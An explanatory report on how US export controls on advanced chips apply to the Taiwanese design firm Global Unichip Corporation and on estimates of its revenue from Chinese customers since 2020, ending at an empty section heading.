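# Global Unichip Corporation's sales to China under US export controls

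## What does GUC do, and how do US export rules reach its Chinese customers?

Global Unichip Corporation (GUC) is a Taiwanese company that designs custom chips for other firms and has them made by TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker. It is based in Hsinchu, trades on the Taiwan Stock Exchange under the code 3443, and has subsidiaries in the United States, Europe, Japan, Korea and China. Some of its customers are mainland Chinese companies. Since 2020 the US Commerce Department has limited the advanced chips these companies can obtain, including chips made in Taiwan as well as American exports. A Taiwanese design company may therefore need a US licence to fill a Chinese order.

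### From design fee to finished chip

An application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC) is a chip for one customer or one task. Many companies that want one cannot do all the work of preparing it for a factory. According to a company flyer, a customer can come to GUC with a specification, a netlist (the list of logic gates and the connections between them), a finished layout, or an order for masks, the patterned plates used to print circuits. GUC completes the remaining work, orders wafers from a foundry (a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs), and manages packaging and testing. TSMC's profile page *Global UniChip Corp* names TSMC as GUC's sole foundry supplier.

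The customer pays in two phases. Non-recurring engineering (NRE) revenue is the fee for designing the chip and making the first samples. Turnkey revenue comes later, from deliveries of finished chips. According to Global Unichip Corp.'s *Consolidated Financial Statements for the Years Ended December 31, 2021 and 2020* (2022), GUC records NRE revenue once it has completed the service and met the contract's conditions. It records the fee in stages instead if it can measure progress, cannot put the work to another use, and has a right to its costs plus a reasonable margin if the customer cancels. It records a sale of goods when the chips reach the customer's specified location.

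GUC's audited revenue in 2025 was NT$34.1 billion, with NT$25.7 billion from goods and NT$8.4 billion from non-recurring engineering (NRE) services, according to Global Unichip Corp.'s handbook *2026 Annual Shareholders’ Meeting* (2026). Turnkey work is the larger but less profitable business. Management attributed a fall in gross margin from 32.4% to 24.8% to turnkey work's growing share of sales.

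The gap between design and production affects how export rules show up in GUC's accounts. If a rule takes effect after GUC has finished a design but before production, GUC keeps the NRE revenue but loses the turnkey revenue that would have followed. A rule can also deter new designs immediately while old ones keep shipping for years.

TSMC is GUC's largest shareholder as well as its supplier. On 23 March 2026 it held 46,687,859 shares, or 34.84%, and all four of GUC's non-independent directors, including the chair, F.C. Tseng, represented it. Its stake was almost the same in late 2021, at 34.83%. The supply relationship matters more here, because GUC has no other foundry to turn to if TSMC declines to make a chip.

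### The Huawei rules of 2020

US export regulations ordinarily govern American goods, but the foreign direct product rule extends them to goods made abroad with US technology, software or equipment. The rule can apply to GUC's chips because of how they are made. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that writes and administers the controls, says in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) that the production of advanced chips "requires U.S. technology, software, and tools". A chip from TSMC's advanced lines can therefore come under US jurisdiction even if it never enters the United States. Whether it then needs a licence depends on the particular rule.

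The 2020 rules applied according to who the customer was. Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, had been on the Entity List since May 2019, but that listing still allowed foreign foundries to make its chips. In May 2020 the Commerce Department extended the foreign direct product rule to any firm that used US technology, software or equipment to produce chips for Huawei, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). The change took effect on 15 May. It covered chips designed by Huawei and its listed affiliates, including its chip arm HiSilicon, but exempted chips already in production if they shipped by 14 September.

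Under the earlier version of the rule, Huawei could still buy a chip that somebody else had designed. The extension of 17 August 2020 dropped the condition about who designed the chip. From then on, a sale needed a licence if a listed Huawei company was a party to it, or if the seller knew that the chip would go into something Huawei made, bought or ordered. The second condition is the more awkward one for a company in GUC's position, because its direct customer may be a different Chinese firm that supplies Huawei. Both versions applied regardless of the chip's speed, and a Chinese company with no Huawei connection could keep ordering as before.

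### October 2022: computing power, interconnect and use

The next rule restricted chips based on their performance. Its chip provisions took effect on 21 October 2022 and added entry 3A090 to the US control list, for integrated circuits that needed a licence to be sent to China. The entry covered a chip only if it met two thresholds. Its computing power, measured in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of each operation, had to be 4,800 or more. Its interconnect speed, the total rate at which it exchanges data with chips other than volatile memory, had to be 600 gigabytes per second or more. Interconnect speed mattered because developers train large AI models on many chips that constantly exchange results.

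A separate provision required a licence for chips of any speed if the seller knew that they were for a supercomputer in China. It defined a supercomputer as a system with at least 100 petaflops at 64-bit precision, or 200 at 32-bit, within 41,600 cubic feet. (A petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations per second.) The rule also placed 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List, many of them connected with supercomputing, under a foreign direct product rule much like the one for Huawei.

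### October 2023: performance density

A designer could keep a chip outside the 2022 definition by slowing its interconnect without reducing its computing power. The Congressional Research Service notes that Nvidia designed chips for China that fell below the thresholds, and the Bureau of Industry and Security concluded that some uncontrolled chips were nearly as capable of training AI models as controlled ones. The October 2023 rule, which took effect on 17 November 2023, replaced the interconnect test with two measures.

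Total processing performance is computing power on much the same scale as before, with a tighter definition:

total processing performance = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second) × (bit length)

A multiply-accumulate operation, the basic step of the matrix arithmetic in neural networks, multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The factor of 2 is there because the industry usually counts this as two operations. Performance density is that total divided by the area, in square millimetres, of the chip's logic dies that are made with non-planar transistors, the fin-shaped kind that TSMC introduced at its 16 nm node. Without a density test, a buyer could make up for a per-chip cap by combining many small, efficient chips.

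| Control entry | Total processing performance | Performance density | Notification route for a datacentre chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any | no |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | no |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 | yes |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 | yes |

The last column refers to a licence exception called Notified Advanced Computing. The seller notifies the Commerce Department 25 days before shipping to China, and the department either lets the sale proceed or requires a licence application. Chips not designed or marketed for datacentres fall outside both entries if they score under 4,800. Those that score 4,800 or more are controlled but eligible for the exception.

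The 2023 rule also required a licence to supply companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, even when they took delivery in a third country. The department added 13 Chinese organisations that were developing advanced computing chips to the Entity List.

### An AI chip under both rules

A hypothetical AI accelerator performs 300 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or 150 trillion multiply-accumulates, on a single 600 mm² die with non-planar transistors. Its total processing performance is 2 × 150 × 8 = 2,400, and its performance density is 2,400 ÷ 600 = 4.0.

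Under the 2022 rule, the chip scored half the 4,800 threshold, so its interconnect speed did not matter. GUC could have supplied it to a Chinese customer without a licence unless one of the Entity List rules applied to the buyer or the chip was for a supercomputer.

Under the 2023 rule, whether 3A090 covers the chip depends on its market. If it is a datacentre chip, its total processing performance of 2,400 and performance density of 4.0 meet both tests in 3A090.b, shown in the third and fourth rows of the table. It then needs a licence for China unless the notification route succeeds, and that route does not help a buyer on the Entity List. If the same chip is for cars or cameras and nobody markets it for datacentres, 3A090 does not cover it.

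A slight cut in performance would not free the datacentre version from the controls. With a score of 2,399, it leaves the third row but stays in the fourth. To leave the fourth row with the same die, its designer would have to cut performance by more than a fifth, to below 240 trillion operations per second, which brings the score under 1,920 and the density under 3.2. Shrinking the die makes matters worse. At 405 mm² or less, the density passes 5.92 and the chip moves into 3A090.a, where a datacentre version can no longer use the notification route.

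The department can also approve sales that require a licence. In August 2025 it approved Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308 for sale in China, on terms that gave the US government 15% of the proceeds, the Congressional Research Service reports.

### A mining chip under both rules

A mining chip is an ASIC that computes the hashes used to mine cryptocurrencies such as Bitcoin. It can be made on as advanced a process node as an AI chip, and 3A090 lists ASICs among the chips it can cover, but a mining chip's status depends on the arithmetic it performs. Bitcoin's hash function, SHA-256, uses 32-bit additions, bit rotations, shifts and logical operations, but no multiplication. A chip that does nothing else performs no multiply-accumulates, so its total processing performance under the 2023 definition is zero. If the chip also has a general-purpose processor, that processor would need a score, but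 a small controller's would be far below 1,600.

The 2022 wording was less clear because it did not limit the count to multiply-accumulates. One Bitcoin hash attempt takes more than a thousand 32-bit additions. If those additions counted, a chip making a trillion attempts per second would score above 32,000, which is several times the threshold. The chip would still fail the interconnect test, because taking in an 80-byte block header and reporting an occasional hit requires far less than 600 gigabytes per second.

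So neither rule's performance test covered an ordinary Bitcoin mining chip. But under the customer rules, the same chip would still need a licence if the buyer were Huawei.

### Since January 2025: the foundry's presumption

All of these tests depend on someone telling the foundry the truth about a design. The 2023 rule gave foundries a warning sign: a package with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that AI accelerators use. By January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security had concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the limits, that contracts could stop a foundry from examining a customer's design file, and that Chinese buyers were using intermediaries and shell companies.

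A US export rule took effect on 16 January 2025, with compliance required from 31 January. When a foundry or packaging company wants to export or transfer a logic chip made at 16/14 nm or below, or with non-planar transistors, it must presume that the chip falls under export classification 3A090.a and is for datacentres. This requirement applies to TSMC and the packaging companies. It affects GUC indirectly, because GUC cannot deliver chips that TSMC will not release.

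Under the January 2025 text, TSMC could rebut the presumption with a datasheet from an "approved" or "authorized" designer. For a chip from any designer, it could instead rely on a transistor count below 30 billion for the final package, provided that TSMC itself did the packaging outside China or that a packager on an approved list attested to the count. The simplest estimate of the count is the die's area multiplied by the density of the process. At an assumed 150 million transistors per square millimetre, a 100 mm² mining chip has 15 billion transistors, which is below the limit. The 600 mm² accelerator has 90 billion, so TSMC would need a datasheet from an approved or authorized designer. That datasheet would show that the accelerator falls outside 3A090.a but within 3A090.b.

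The initial list of approved designers has 33 names, including the Taiwanese companies MediaTek and Realtek but not GUC. Until 13 April 2026, GUC could still qualify as an authorized designer if it agreed to supply information that TSMC then reported to the department every quarter. This status was open to companies headquartered in Taiwan whose ultimate parent was not Chinese. After that date, a company must apply for approval to hold the status, which lapses 180 days after it applies. A company that applied on 13 April would have lost the status on 10 October 2026 unless it had been approved. GUC's current status therefore depends on whether and when it applied.

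A harder problem for a design-service company is that the rule added five definitions to the regulations but did not define "designer". When a Chinese client writes the specification or the netlist and GUC completes the layout, either could plausibly be the designer. If it is GUC, a datasheet from GUC could suffice while GUC is approved or authorized. If it is the client, only the transistor count can be used, because a company headquartered in China can be neither approved nor authorized.

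A new interim rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, has narrowed that remaining route. The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), focuses on Chinese use of datacentres in third countries, but the rule also covers chip design and fabrication. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule leaves fewer ways to rebut the presumption when a chip's designer is neither approved nor authorized. Chinese clients are by definition neither, and the presumption applies to their mining and networking chips as well as to AI accelerators. The rule also restores earlier licence requirements for advanced computing chips bound for several groups of countries, including China's group.

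In September 2025 the US Commerce Department extended its end-user controls to affiliates of listed organisations. The change would have required suppliers such as GUC to check a Chinese customer's owners as well as whether the customer itself was listed. The department suspended the rule in November 2025, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extends the suspension until 10 January 2027.

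## How much of GUC's revenue has come from China?

GUC's revenue from China rose from NT$3.0 billion in 2020 to NT$5.6 billion in 2021 and about NT$8.3 billion in 2022, then levelled off at about NT$8.1 billion in 2023. China's share of total revenue fell from 36.8% in 2021 to about 31% in 2023 because sales elsewhere grew faster. The evidence supports only a range for 2024. Total revenue has since grown so much that China's share could have more than halved even if revenue from China did not fall.

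### The figures and where they come from

GUC's *Annual Report 2021* (2022) includes audited regional figures for 2020 and 2021. The China figures for 2022, 2023 and 2024 come from secondary sources.

The China revenue figures for 2022 and 2023 come from TradingView, a market-data website. It gives NT$8.11 billion for "last year" and NT$8.26 billion for the year before. "Last year" is 2023, because TradingView's total revenue for that year, NT$26.24 billion, matches the NT$26,241 million that GUC announced for 2023. The match also makes the data slightly more credible, though it does not verify the China figure.

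The regional shares for late 2024 come from Quartr's *Global Unichip (3443) Q4 2024 earnings summary* (2025). Quartr, a financial-data company, generates summaries from companies' slides, filings and earnings calls, and warns that its AI can make mistakes. The 33% share for the first nine months of 2024 is a reported interim figure, and GUC's auditors review interim accounts but do not fully audit them.

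Total revenue is better documented. The 2019 total comes from the results slides in GUC's *Annual Report 2020* (2021), and the 2025 total comes from the audited results in GUC's *2026 Annual Shareholders’ Meeting Handbook* (2026). The latest total, for the first nine months of 2026, is in Quartr's *Global Unichip (3443) investor relations material*.

| Period | Total revenue (NT$ million) | China revenue (NT$ million) | China's share | US share | Basis of regional figures |
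|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 10,710 | – | – | – | – |
| 2020 | 13,569 | 3,048 | 22.5% | 30.0% | audited accounts |
| 2021 | 15,108 | 5,554 | 36.8% | 21.8% | audited accounts |
| 2022 | 24,040 | about 8,260 | about 34% | – | TradingView |
| 2023 | 26,241 | about 8,110 | about 31% | below 31% | TradingView |
| 2024, January to September | 19,022 | about 6,280 | 33% | – | reported share |
| 2024, October to December | 6,022 | at most 2,050 | at most 34% | 41% | Quartr |
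| 2024, full year | 25,044 | about 6,280 to 8,320 | about 25% to 33% | – | sum of the two rows above |
| 2025 | 34,141 | – | – | – | – |
| 2026, January to September | 44,099 | – | – | – | – |

A dash means the regional figure is missing. The US entry for 2023 is an upper limit because TradingView lists China as GUC's largest region that year, so the US share must have been smaller than China's.

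### China's growth in 2021

GUC's revenue from China rose by NT$2,506 million, or 82%, in 2021, while its total revenue rose by NT$1,538 million. Revenue from all other regions combined therefore fell by NT$968 million, or 9%.

GUC's revenue from the United States, its largest market in 2020, fell by NT$774 million in 2021, to NT$3,298 million, and China became its largest market. Revenue from Korea fell by NT$783 million and from Europe by NT$457 million. Revenue from Japan roughly doubled, rising by NT$716 million, and revenue from Taiwan rose by NT$330 million.

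China's share rose mostly because revenue from China grew. If revenue from every other region had stayed at its 2020 level, that growth alone would have lifted China's share from 22.5% to 34.5%. The decline in revenue from other regions accounts for the remaining increase of about two points.

GUC's total revenue fell 20% in 2019, from NT$13,460 million to NT$10,710 million, but recovered in 2020 to just above its 2018 level. Starting from 2020 therefore doesn't exaggerate the rise by measuring from an unusually poor year for the company as a whole, though total revenue doesn't show whether 2020 was a poor year for sales to China.

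### A smaller share of a larger total in 2022 and 2023

If TradingView's figure is right, China revenue grew by NT$2.7 billion in 2022, a larger increase than in 2021. China's share still fell from 36.8% to about 34%, because GUC's total revenue grew faster (59%) than its China revenue (49%).

In 2023, China revenue fell by about NT$150 million, or less than 2%. This is about one week of that year's sales to China, so a few deliveries falling just before or after the year's end could explain it. Revenue from the rest of the world grew by about NT$2.35 billion. If China revenue had stayed at its 2022 level, its share would still have dropped to about 31.3%, so nearly all of the fall in share came from growth elsewhere.

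### The range for 2024

A 33% China share of GUC's NT$19,022 million revenue for the first nine months of 2024 is about NT$6.3 billion. In the fourth quarter, according to Quartr, the United States accounted for 41% of sales, and Taiwan, China and the United States together for 75%, which leaves 34% for Taiwan and China combined. Revenue from China that quarter was therefore at most about NT$2.05 billion, even if Taiwan bought nothing.

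Adding that ceiling to the nine-month figure gives a full-year maximum of about NT$8.3 billion. The minimum is about NT$6.3 billion, if GUC sold nothing to China in the fourth quarter, but neither extreme is likely.

The 2023 figure of NT$8.11 billion is near the top of this range. For 2024 to match it, China would have had to account for about 30% of fourth-quarter revenue, leaving less than 4% for Taiwan, whose share was about 18% in both 2020 and 2021. If Taiwan's share was 18% again, China's was 16%, and China revenue for the year was about NT$7.2 billion, some 11% below 2023. That estimate depends on the assumed share for Taiwan, but a decline in 2024 looks more likely than not.

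The period the regional shares cover is also unclear. Quartr lists them with fourth-quarter figures but doesn't date them, and the same summary includes full-year results. If they are full-year shares, revenue from China was at most 34% of NT$25,044 million, or about NT$8.5 billion. To match 2023, Taiwan's share would have to be less than 2%, so a decline is still more likely.

If the figures are read as quarterly, the United States was again a larger source of GUC's revenue than China by the end of 2024. It accounted for 41% of revenue, or about NT$2.5 billion, which was three-quarters of what GUC earned there in all of 2021.

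### Share and money after 2024

GUC's total revenue grew by 36% in 2025, to NT$34.1 billion, so China's share could have fallen even if its purchases did not. If revenue from China had been the same in 2025 as in 2023, China's share would have fallen from about 31% to about 24%. To keep a 31% share, revenue from China would have had to reach about NT$10.6 billion, or NT$2.4 billion more than in 2023.

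The same check works for any two periods of equal length:

break-even share = earlier share × earlier total revenue ÷ later total revenue

GUC's total revenue rose from NT$19.0 billion in the first nine months of 2024 to NT$44.1 billion in the same months of 2026. China's share was 33% in 2024, so revenue from China has fallen only if its 2026 share is below about 14% (33% × 19,022 ÷ 44,099). If the share dropped to 20%, China revenue would still have grown by about 40%, to NT$8.8 billion. If it dropped to 10%, China revenue would have fallen by about 30%, to NT$4.4 billion.

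China's share of revenue for January to September 2025 could be well above its share for the full year, even with steady sales to China, because the fourth quarter supplied about 70% of the year's growth. Quartr's *Global Unichip (3443) Q3 2025 earnings summary* (2025) reports revenue of NT$21,741 million for the first nine months, which leaves NT$12,400 million for the fourth quarter. Quartr attributes growth in the first quarter partly to US demand, which fits the high US share at the end of 2024, but this covers only one quarter and includes no figure for China.

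GUC reports in New Taiwan dollars, so when a customer pays in another currency, exchange rates can change the revenue GUC records even if it sells the same number of chips. GUC's management listed exchange-rate fluctuations among the disruptions of 2025.

### What "country of sales region" may hide

GUC classifies revenue in its accounts "mainly based on the country of sales region". This could mean the customer's billing address, the place of delivery or the territory of the sales office that handles the customer. The last is possible because GUC has subsidiaries in Shanghai and Nanjing. "Mainly" also allows for exceptions, and the note to the accounts gives no rule for them.

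The note divides all revenue among China, the United States, Taiwan, Japan, Korea and Europe, with no row for Hong Kong, Singapore or "other". Any sale to a buyer in Singapore must therefore be in one of those six rows, but a reader cannot tell which.

Chinese companies can buy through purchasing arms in Hong Kong or Singapore. If GUC counts such a sale under Taiwan, for example, its China revenue understates what Chinese companies bought. The same is true if GUC counts an order from a Chinese company's American subsidiary under the United States.

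The error can also go in the opposite direction. A European carmaker's Shanghai subsidiary might order a chip for cars built in China, and GUC could reasonably count the order as China revenue even though the customer isn't Chinese-owned. Similarly, an American electronics company might have its Chinese manufacturer buy chips for products sold outside China. A chip sold to Taiwan may not stay there, since an assembler can put it into equipment for a buyer in China.

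The share of GUC's revenue that comes from China measures its commercial exposure to the region, but it is only a rough guide to the share that US export rules could stop. The October 2023 rule also covers Chinese-owned buyers abroad, so GUC could need a licence for a sale outside its China row. Much of what is inside the row may not need a licence, because of the chip's performance or the buyer's identity.

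Changes in classification could distort the trend as well as the level. If a customer moved its purchasing office from California to Shanghai, China revenue would rise and US revenue would fall even if its orders stayed the same. The 2021 figures fit this pattern, since revenue rose in China and fell in the United States, Korea and Europe. The three declines total NT$2,014 million. Even if all of that revenue had moved to China, China would still have gained NT$492 million from other sources. More revenue may have moved if new business in those three regions offset part of the loss, but relocated orders would have to be very large to explain the whole increase.

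Revenue also lags behind orders. GUC began 2021 with NT$2,382 million of contract liabilities, which are mostly customers' payments for work not yet delivered. It recognised NT$2,098 million of that balance as revenue during the year, or 14% of its 2021 revenue. By the end of the year, contract liabilities had more than doubled, to NT$5,314 million. The accounts do not divide these balances by region, so it is unclear how much of the later growth in China revenue came from orders that Chinese customers had placed and partly paid for by the end of 2021.

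## What did Chinese customers buy from GUC, and who were they?

In November 2024 a Taiwanese newspaper reported that GUC's main Chinese clients bought chips made on older process nodes for consumer products. GUC does not name these clients. The mix may have been different in 2021, the year China became GUC's largest market. Based on its accounts, AI chips could have made up as much as 47% of its China revenue that year. Mining chips were a large business for GUC by late 2024, but the reported demand came from North America.

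### Unnamed customers

International accounting rules require a company to disclose how much revenue it earns from any customer that accounts for 10% or more of the total, but not who the customer is. Global Unichip Corp. (GUC) reported one such customer in 2020, "Customer B", at NT$1,498 million, and one in 2021, "Customer A", at NT$1,617 million. Each made up 11% of that year's revenue. GUC doesn't disclose where either customer is located or what it bought.

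GUC did not necessarily lose a big customer when Customer A replaced Customer B on the list. The threshold, 10% of total revenue, rose from NT$1,357 million in 2020 to NT$1,511 million in 2021, so Customer B could have bought as much in 2021 as in 2020 and still dropped off. Customer A must have increased its purchases by at least NT$260 million.

The same figures limit how much GUC could have depended on one Chinese customer. If Customer A was Chinese, it accounted for at most 29% of the NT$5,554 million that GUC booked from China in 2021. Every other customer contributed less than 10% of GUC's total revenue, so Customer A and two customers just under that threshold would together have brought in only about NT$4.6 billion. GUC therefore had at least four customers in China that year. In 2020 it had at least three, and one customer could have accounted for as much as 49% of China revenue.

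GUC also divides its revenue between system houses, which sell finished equipment, and fabless companies, which sell chips but own no factory. In 2021, fabless customers in all regions spent NT$5,009 million, which was NT$546 million less than GUC's China revenue. At least NT$546 million of the China revenue, about a tenth, must therefore have come from system houses.

None of this identifies a company. GUC's shareholder reports for 2020 and 2021 describe customers only by line of business, such as "a renowned consumer electronics chip customer". Names are more likely to come from the customers themselves, because Chinese companies applying for a stock market listing disclose their largest suppliers, though some use code names.

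### How much could have been AI?

GUC reports revenue by region, by application and by process node, but it does not combine them. A reader can see how much AI revenue GUC had and how much China revenue, but not how much revenue was both. The two totals still set a ceiling, because AI sales to China cannot exceed AI sales to the whole world:

highest possible AI share of China revenue = total AI revenue ÷ China revenue

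For 2021, this is 2,620 ÷ 5,554, or 47%. The table applies the same calculation to each application and node in GUC's audited accounts. "No limit" means that GUC's revenue from the category exceeded its revenue from China, so all of its China revenue could in principle have come from that category.

| Category | Revenue 2020 (NT$ million) | Revenue 2021 (NT$ million) | Highest possible share of China revenue, 2020 | Highest possible share of China revenue, 2021 |
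|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital consumer | 6,556 | 5,986 | no limit | no limit |
| Networking | 2,999 | 3,589 | 98% | 65% |
| AI and machine learning | 1,475 | 2,620 | 48% | 47% |
| Industry | 1,813 | 1,874 | 59% | 34% |
| Other applications | 727 | 1,039 | 24% | 19% |
| 7 nm | 1,189 | 2,909 | 39% | 52% |
| 16 nm | 2,916 | 3,935 | 96% | 71% |
| 28 nm | 3,603 | 2,522 | no limit | 45% |
| 40 nm and older | 5,432 | 5,429 | no limit | 98% |

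The 47% is an upper limit on AI's share of GUC's China revenue. The true share was probably much lower, since 47% would require all of GUC's AI chips and AI design work to have been sold to Chinese customers. If Chinese customers had bought the same mix as GUC's customers overall, AI would have made up 17% of China revenue. The share could also have been zero, because GUC's revenue outside China was large enough to include all its AI sales.

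The ceiling also depends on how GUC labels its chips. In 2020, for example, GUC was developing a 7 nm switch chip for very large datacentres. A switch chip passes data between servers, so GUC could reasonably count it under networking even if the servers run AI.

The breakdown of sales by process node is even less informative about what Chinese customers bought. In 2021, sales at 7 nm and 16 nm together were NT$6.8 billion, and sales at 28 nm and older were almost NT$8.0 billion. Each total exceeds China revenue, so the accounts are consistent with advanced chips making up all of Chinese customers' purchases or none of them.

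The 47% ceiling should not be applied to later years, because AI revenue was rising fast at the end of 2021. AI made up about 8% of GUC's revenue in the first half of 2021 and about 12% in the first nine months, according to the company's slides. Together with the audited total for the year, these shares imply AI revenue of roughly NT$0.5 billion in the first half, NT$0.7 billion in the third quarter and NT$1.4 billion in the fourth. Four quarters at the fourth-quarter rate would total NT$5.6 billion, or about two-thirds of GUC's estimated China revenue in 2022. The ceiling for 2022 would be above 47% if company-wide AI revenue exceeded about NT$3.9 billion.

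By the end of 2024 the method no longer gives a useful limit. Quartr puts digital consumer products at 37–38% of GUC's fourth-quarter sales and "Others", mainly cryptocurrency, at 26%. That leaves up to 37% for AI, networking and industry combined. China's share was at most 34%, so all of its purchases could have been in those three categories. GUC had also moved beyond 7 nm, the most advanced node in its 2021 accounts. Work at 5 nm and below supplied a third of design revenue and a quarter of turnkey revenue, or about NT$1.6 billion in total for the quarter. Most of that turnkey revenue came from 3 nm projects.

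### Home-grown chips and "strategic projects"

GUC's management linked its growth to China's effort to replace foreign chips. GUC's *2021 Annual General Shareholders’ Meeting Handbook* (2021) attributes part of the worldwide ASIC market's growth in 2020 to Chinese demand, which it says the Chinese government had encouraged to develop home-grown chips. GUC's *2022 Annual Shareholders’ Meeting* (2022) again lists "thriving demand for chip independence in China" among the causes of ASIC growth, alongside demand from the world's large technology companies.

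Both statements describe the market as a whole, and management had an interest in presenting a favourable trend to shareholders. But they are consistent with the sharp rise in China revenue in 2021, and management had told shareholders in advance that it expected the home-grown trend to help drive growth that year.

The products behind this demand are harder to establish, because management did not break down the products it cited by region. GUC attributed the 44% rise in NRE revenue in 2020 mainly to AI, 5G and networking, and to more design projects on advanced nodes. Turnkey revenue grew 19%, driven by chips for games, solid-state storage, datacentres and drones. GUC said turnkey growth in 2021 came mainly from chips for AI and Chromebook laptops, and from baseboard management controllers, which let operators monitor servers remotely.

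GUC's "strategic projects" of 2020 may offer a clue about its Chinese customers. GUC says the customer had completed the chip design in-house, and GUC supplied only the later engineering and production work. GUC earned less on these projects because they used less of its own design technology, and it blamed them for a fall in gross margin from 33% to 30%. It accepted the lower margin in the hope of revenue once the chips went into production.

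A Chinese company with a design team but no direct access to TSMC's factories would fit this description, but so would an American or Japanese one, and GUC did not say where the customers were. Any Chinese customers would be the clients most exposed to the dispute over who counts as a chip's "designer" under the January 2025 foundry rule, because they had done most of the design themselves.

The 7 nm figures show how such a project could appear in the accounts over time. In 2020, Global Unichip Corp. (GUC) booked NT$1,189 million of revenue from 7 nm design work and none from 7 nm chip sales. In 2021, it booked NT$1,501 million from design work and its first 7 nm chip sales, worth NT$1,409 million. China revenue also jumped that year, AI revenue rose by NT$1,145 million, and Customer A's purchases passed the 10% threshold. One large Chinese AI customer could explain part of all four changes,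 but four unrelated customers could explain them equally well, and nothing in GUC's disclosures favours the single-customer explanation.

### Consumer chips on mature nodes

The most direct description of GUC's Chinese clients comes from the *Commercial Times*, a Taiwanese business newspaper. TrendForce's *Trump’s Tariff Storm Spurs Taiwan’s ASIC Firms to Seek Refuge* (2024) relayed its report on 28 November 2024, when the industry expected new US limits on Chinese chip companies and on exports of high-bandwidth memory. The newspaper said GUC's major Chinese clients focused on mature processes and consumer applications, so the expected rules would have little effect on the company. GUC added that it then had no customers in China for products related to high-bandwidth memory.

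The statement about memory is more specific than the other. A company with no such customers in China probably doesn't supply large AI accelerators there, but it could still supply smaller AI chips that work with ordinary memory, such as the chips in cameras or household devices.

Because GUC said "currently" in 2024, its statement also doesn't cover earlier years. By the end of 2020, GUC had helped four customers bring chips with high-bandwidth memory into mass production, mainly for AI and high-performance computing. It did not disclose their locations. One or more of them could have been Chinese at the time, which would not contradict the 2024 statement.

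The newspaper's account deserves some caution, since GUC had good reason to reassure investors just before a new round of restrictions, and the account covers only "major" clients. But the sales figures are consistent with it. According to Quartr, consumer products made up 37–38% of GUC's sales in the fourth quarter of 2024, a share large enough to include everything GUC sold to China.

If the description is right, Chinese clients could have paid GUC at most about NT$220 million for new designs in that quarter. Nodes of 16 nm and below supplied 88% of its design revenue, and NT$220 million is the remaining 12%, which would include all revenue from mature nodes if "mature" means 28 nm and older. Mature nodes had supplied about 33% of design project revenue in 2020 and 26% in 2021. If GUC's Chinese business was worth much more than NT$220 million a quarter, it would therefore consist mainly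 of repeat deliveries of chips that GUC had already designed, and it would shrink as the products containing them went out of production.

GUC reported that its revenue from consumer electronics fell 12% in 2025, which management blamed on uncertainty over tariffs. If Quartr's figure for the consumer share applies to all of 2024, this revenue fell from about NT$9.4 billion to about NT$8.3 billion, or 24% of GUC's total in 2025. In that case, China's share of revenue could exceed 24% only if Chinese customers also bought non-consumer products.

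GUC's Chinese customers may have included car companies, but its automotive revenue is not broken down by region. That revenue grew 225% in 2025, which management credited to driver assistance and intelligent driving. TrendForce reports that Alchip, a competing Taiwanese chip design company, was seeking partnerships with Chinese electric-car makers in late 2024 because it saw the car industry as less politically sensitive.

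### Mining chips from 2017 to 2026

GUC's accounts don't list mining chips separately. In 2024, mining chips made up most of the category "Others", and an earlier boom seems to appear in the same category. GUC's slides show that "Others" made up between 25% and 30% of revenue in both 2017 and 2018, or roughly NT$3 billion to NT$4 billion a year. In 2019 the share dropped to 7%, about NT$750 million. This fall of at least NT$2.6 billion accounts for nearly all of the NT$2.75 billion decline in GUC's total revenue that year.

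The timing fits cryptocurrency mining. Bitcoin's price peaked in December 2017 and fell steeply during 2018, and orders for mining chips tend to follow the price after a delay. However, GUC did not label the contents of "Others" on those slides, so the link to mining is inferred from the dates and from how GUC used the category later. GUC also did not divide the category by region. Chinese companies made most of the world's mining machines at the time, so the buyers were plausibly Chinese, but this does not establish that they were.

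If GUC's accounts for 2020 and 2021 already counted mining chips under "Others", those chips made up at most 24% of China revenue in 2020 and 19% in 2021. Total revenue from "Others" grew by only NT$313 million in 2021, so mining chips can account for little of the NT$2,506 million increase in China revenue that year unless sales of "Others" outside China fell sharply.

When mining revenue returned in 2024, the reported buyers were in North America. According to TrendForce, the *Commercial Times* found clear demand from North American customers in the second half of the year and expected it to raise the region's share of GUC's revenue further in 2025. The regional figures are consistent with this. The US share of revenue was 29% in the first nine months of 2024 and, according to Quartr, 41% in the fourth quarter. But cryptocurrency's share of up to 26% could fit within either that 41% or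 the combined 34% from China and Taiwan, so the main evidence for American buyers is the newspaper's report.

After 2024 the mining business is harder to track, because Global Unichip Corp. groups cryptocurrency with AI servers and high-performance computing as "cloud products". Revenue from these products rose 83% in 2025. That year the auditors gave special attention to sales of goods to "specific customers", citing volatile demand, according to Quartr's *Global Unichip (3443) Q4 2025 earnings summary* (2026). In 2021 they had focused on the value of unsold inventory. The change suggests that a few large buyers had become more important, though the summary does not identify them.

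Growth continued in 2026, with second-quarter turnkey revenue almost three times its level a year earlier, according to Quartr's *Global Unichip (3443) Q2 2026 earnings summary* (2026), which attributes first-quarter growth to cloud and automotive products. It is unclear how much of the cloud total came from mining chips, some of which Chinese customers may have bought.

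## Did the export rules reduce GUC's sales to China?

The rules of 2020, 2022 and 2023 do not appear to have reduced GUC's sales to China. China revenue rose in the year after the Huawei rules. It stopped growing after October 2022, but growth elsewhere slowed by just as much, and sales to China then held steady until September 2024. They probably fell in the last quarter of 2024, when TSMC began checking Chinese AI chip orders more strictly, though those checks are unlikely to explain the whole fall. The regional figures end with that quarter, so any effect in 2025 and 2026 has to be inferred from the kinds of chips GUC sold.

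### Company revenue around each rule

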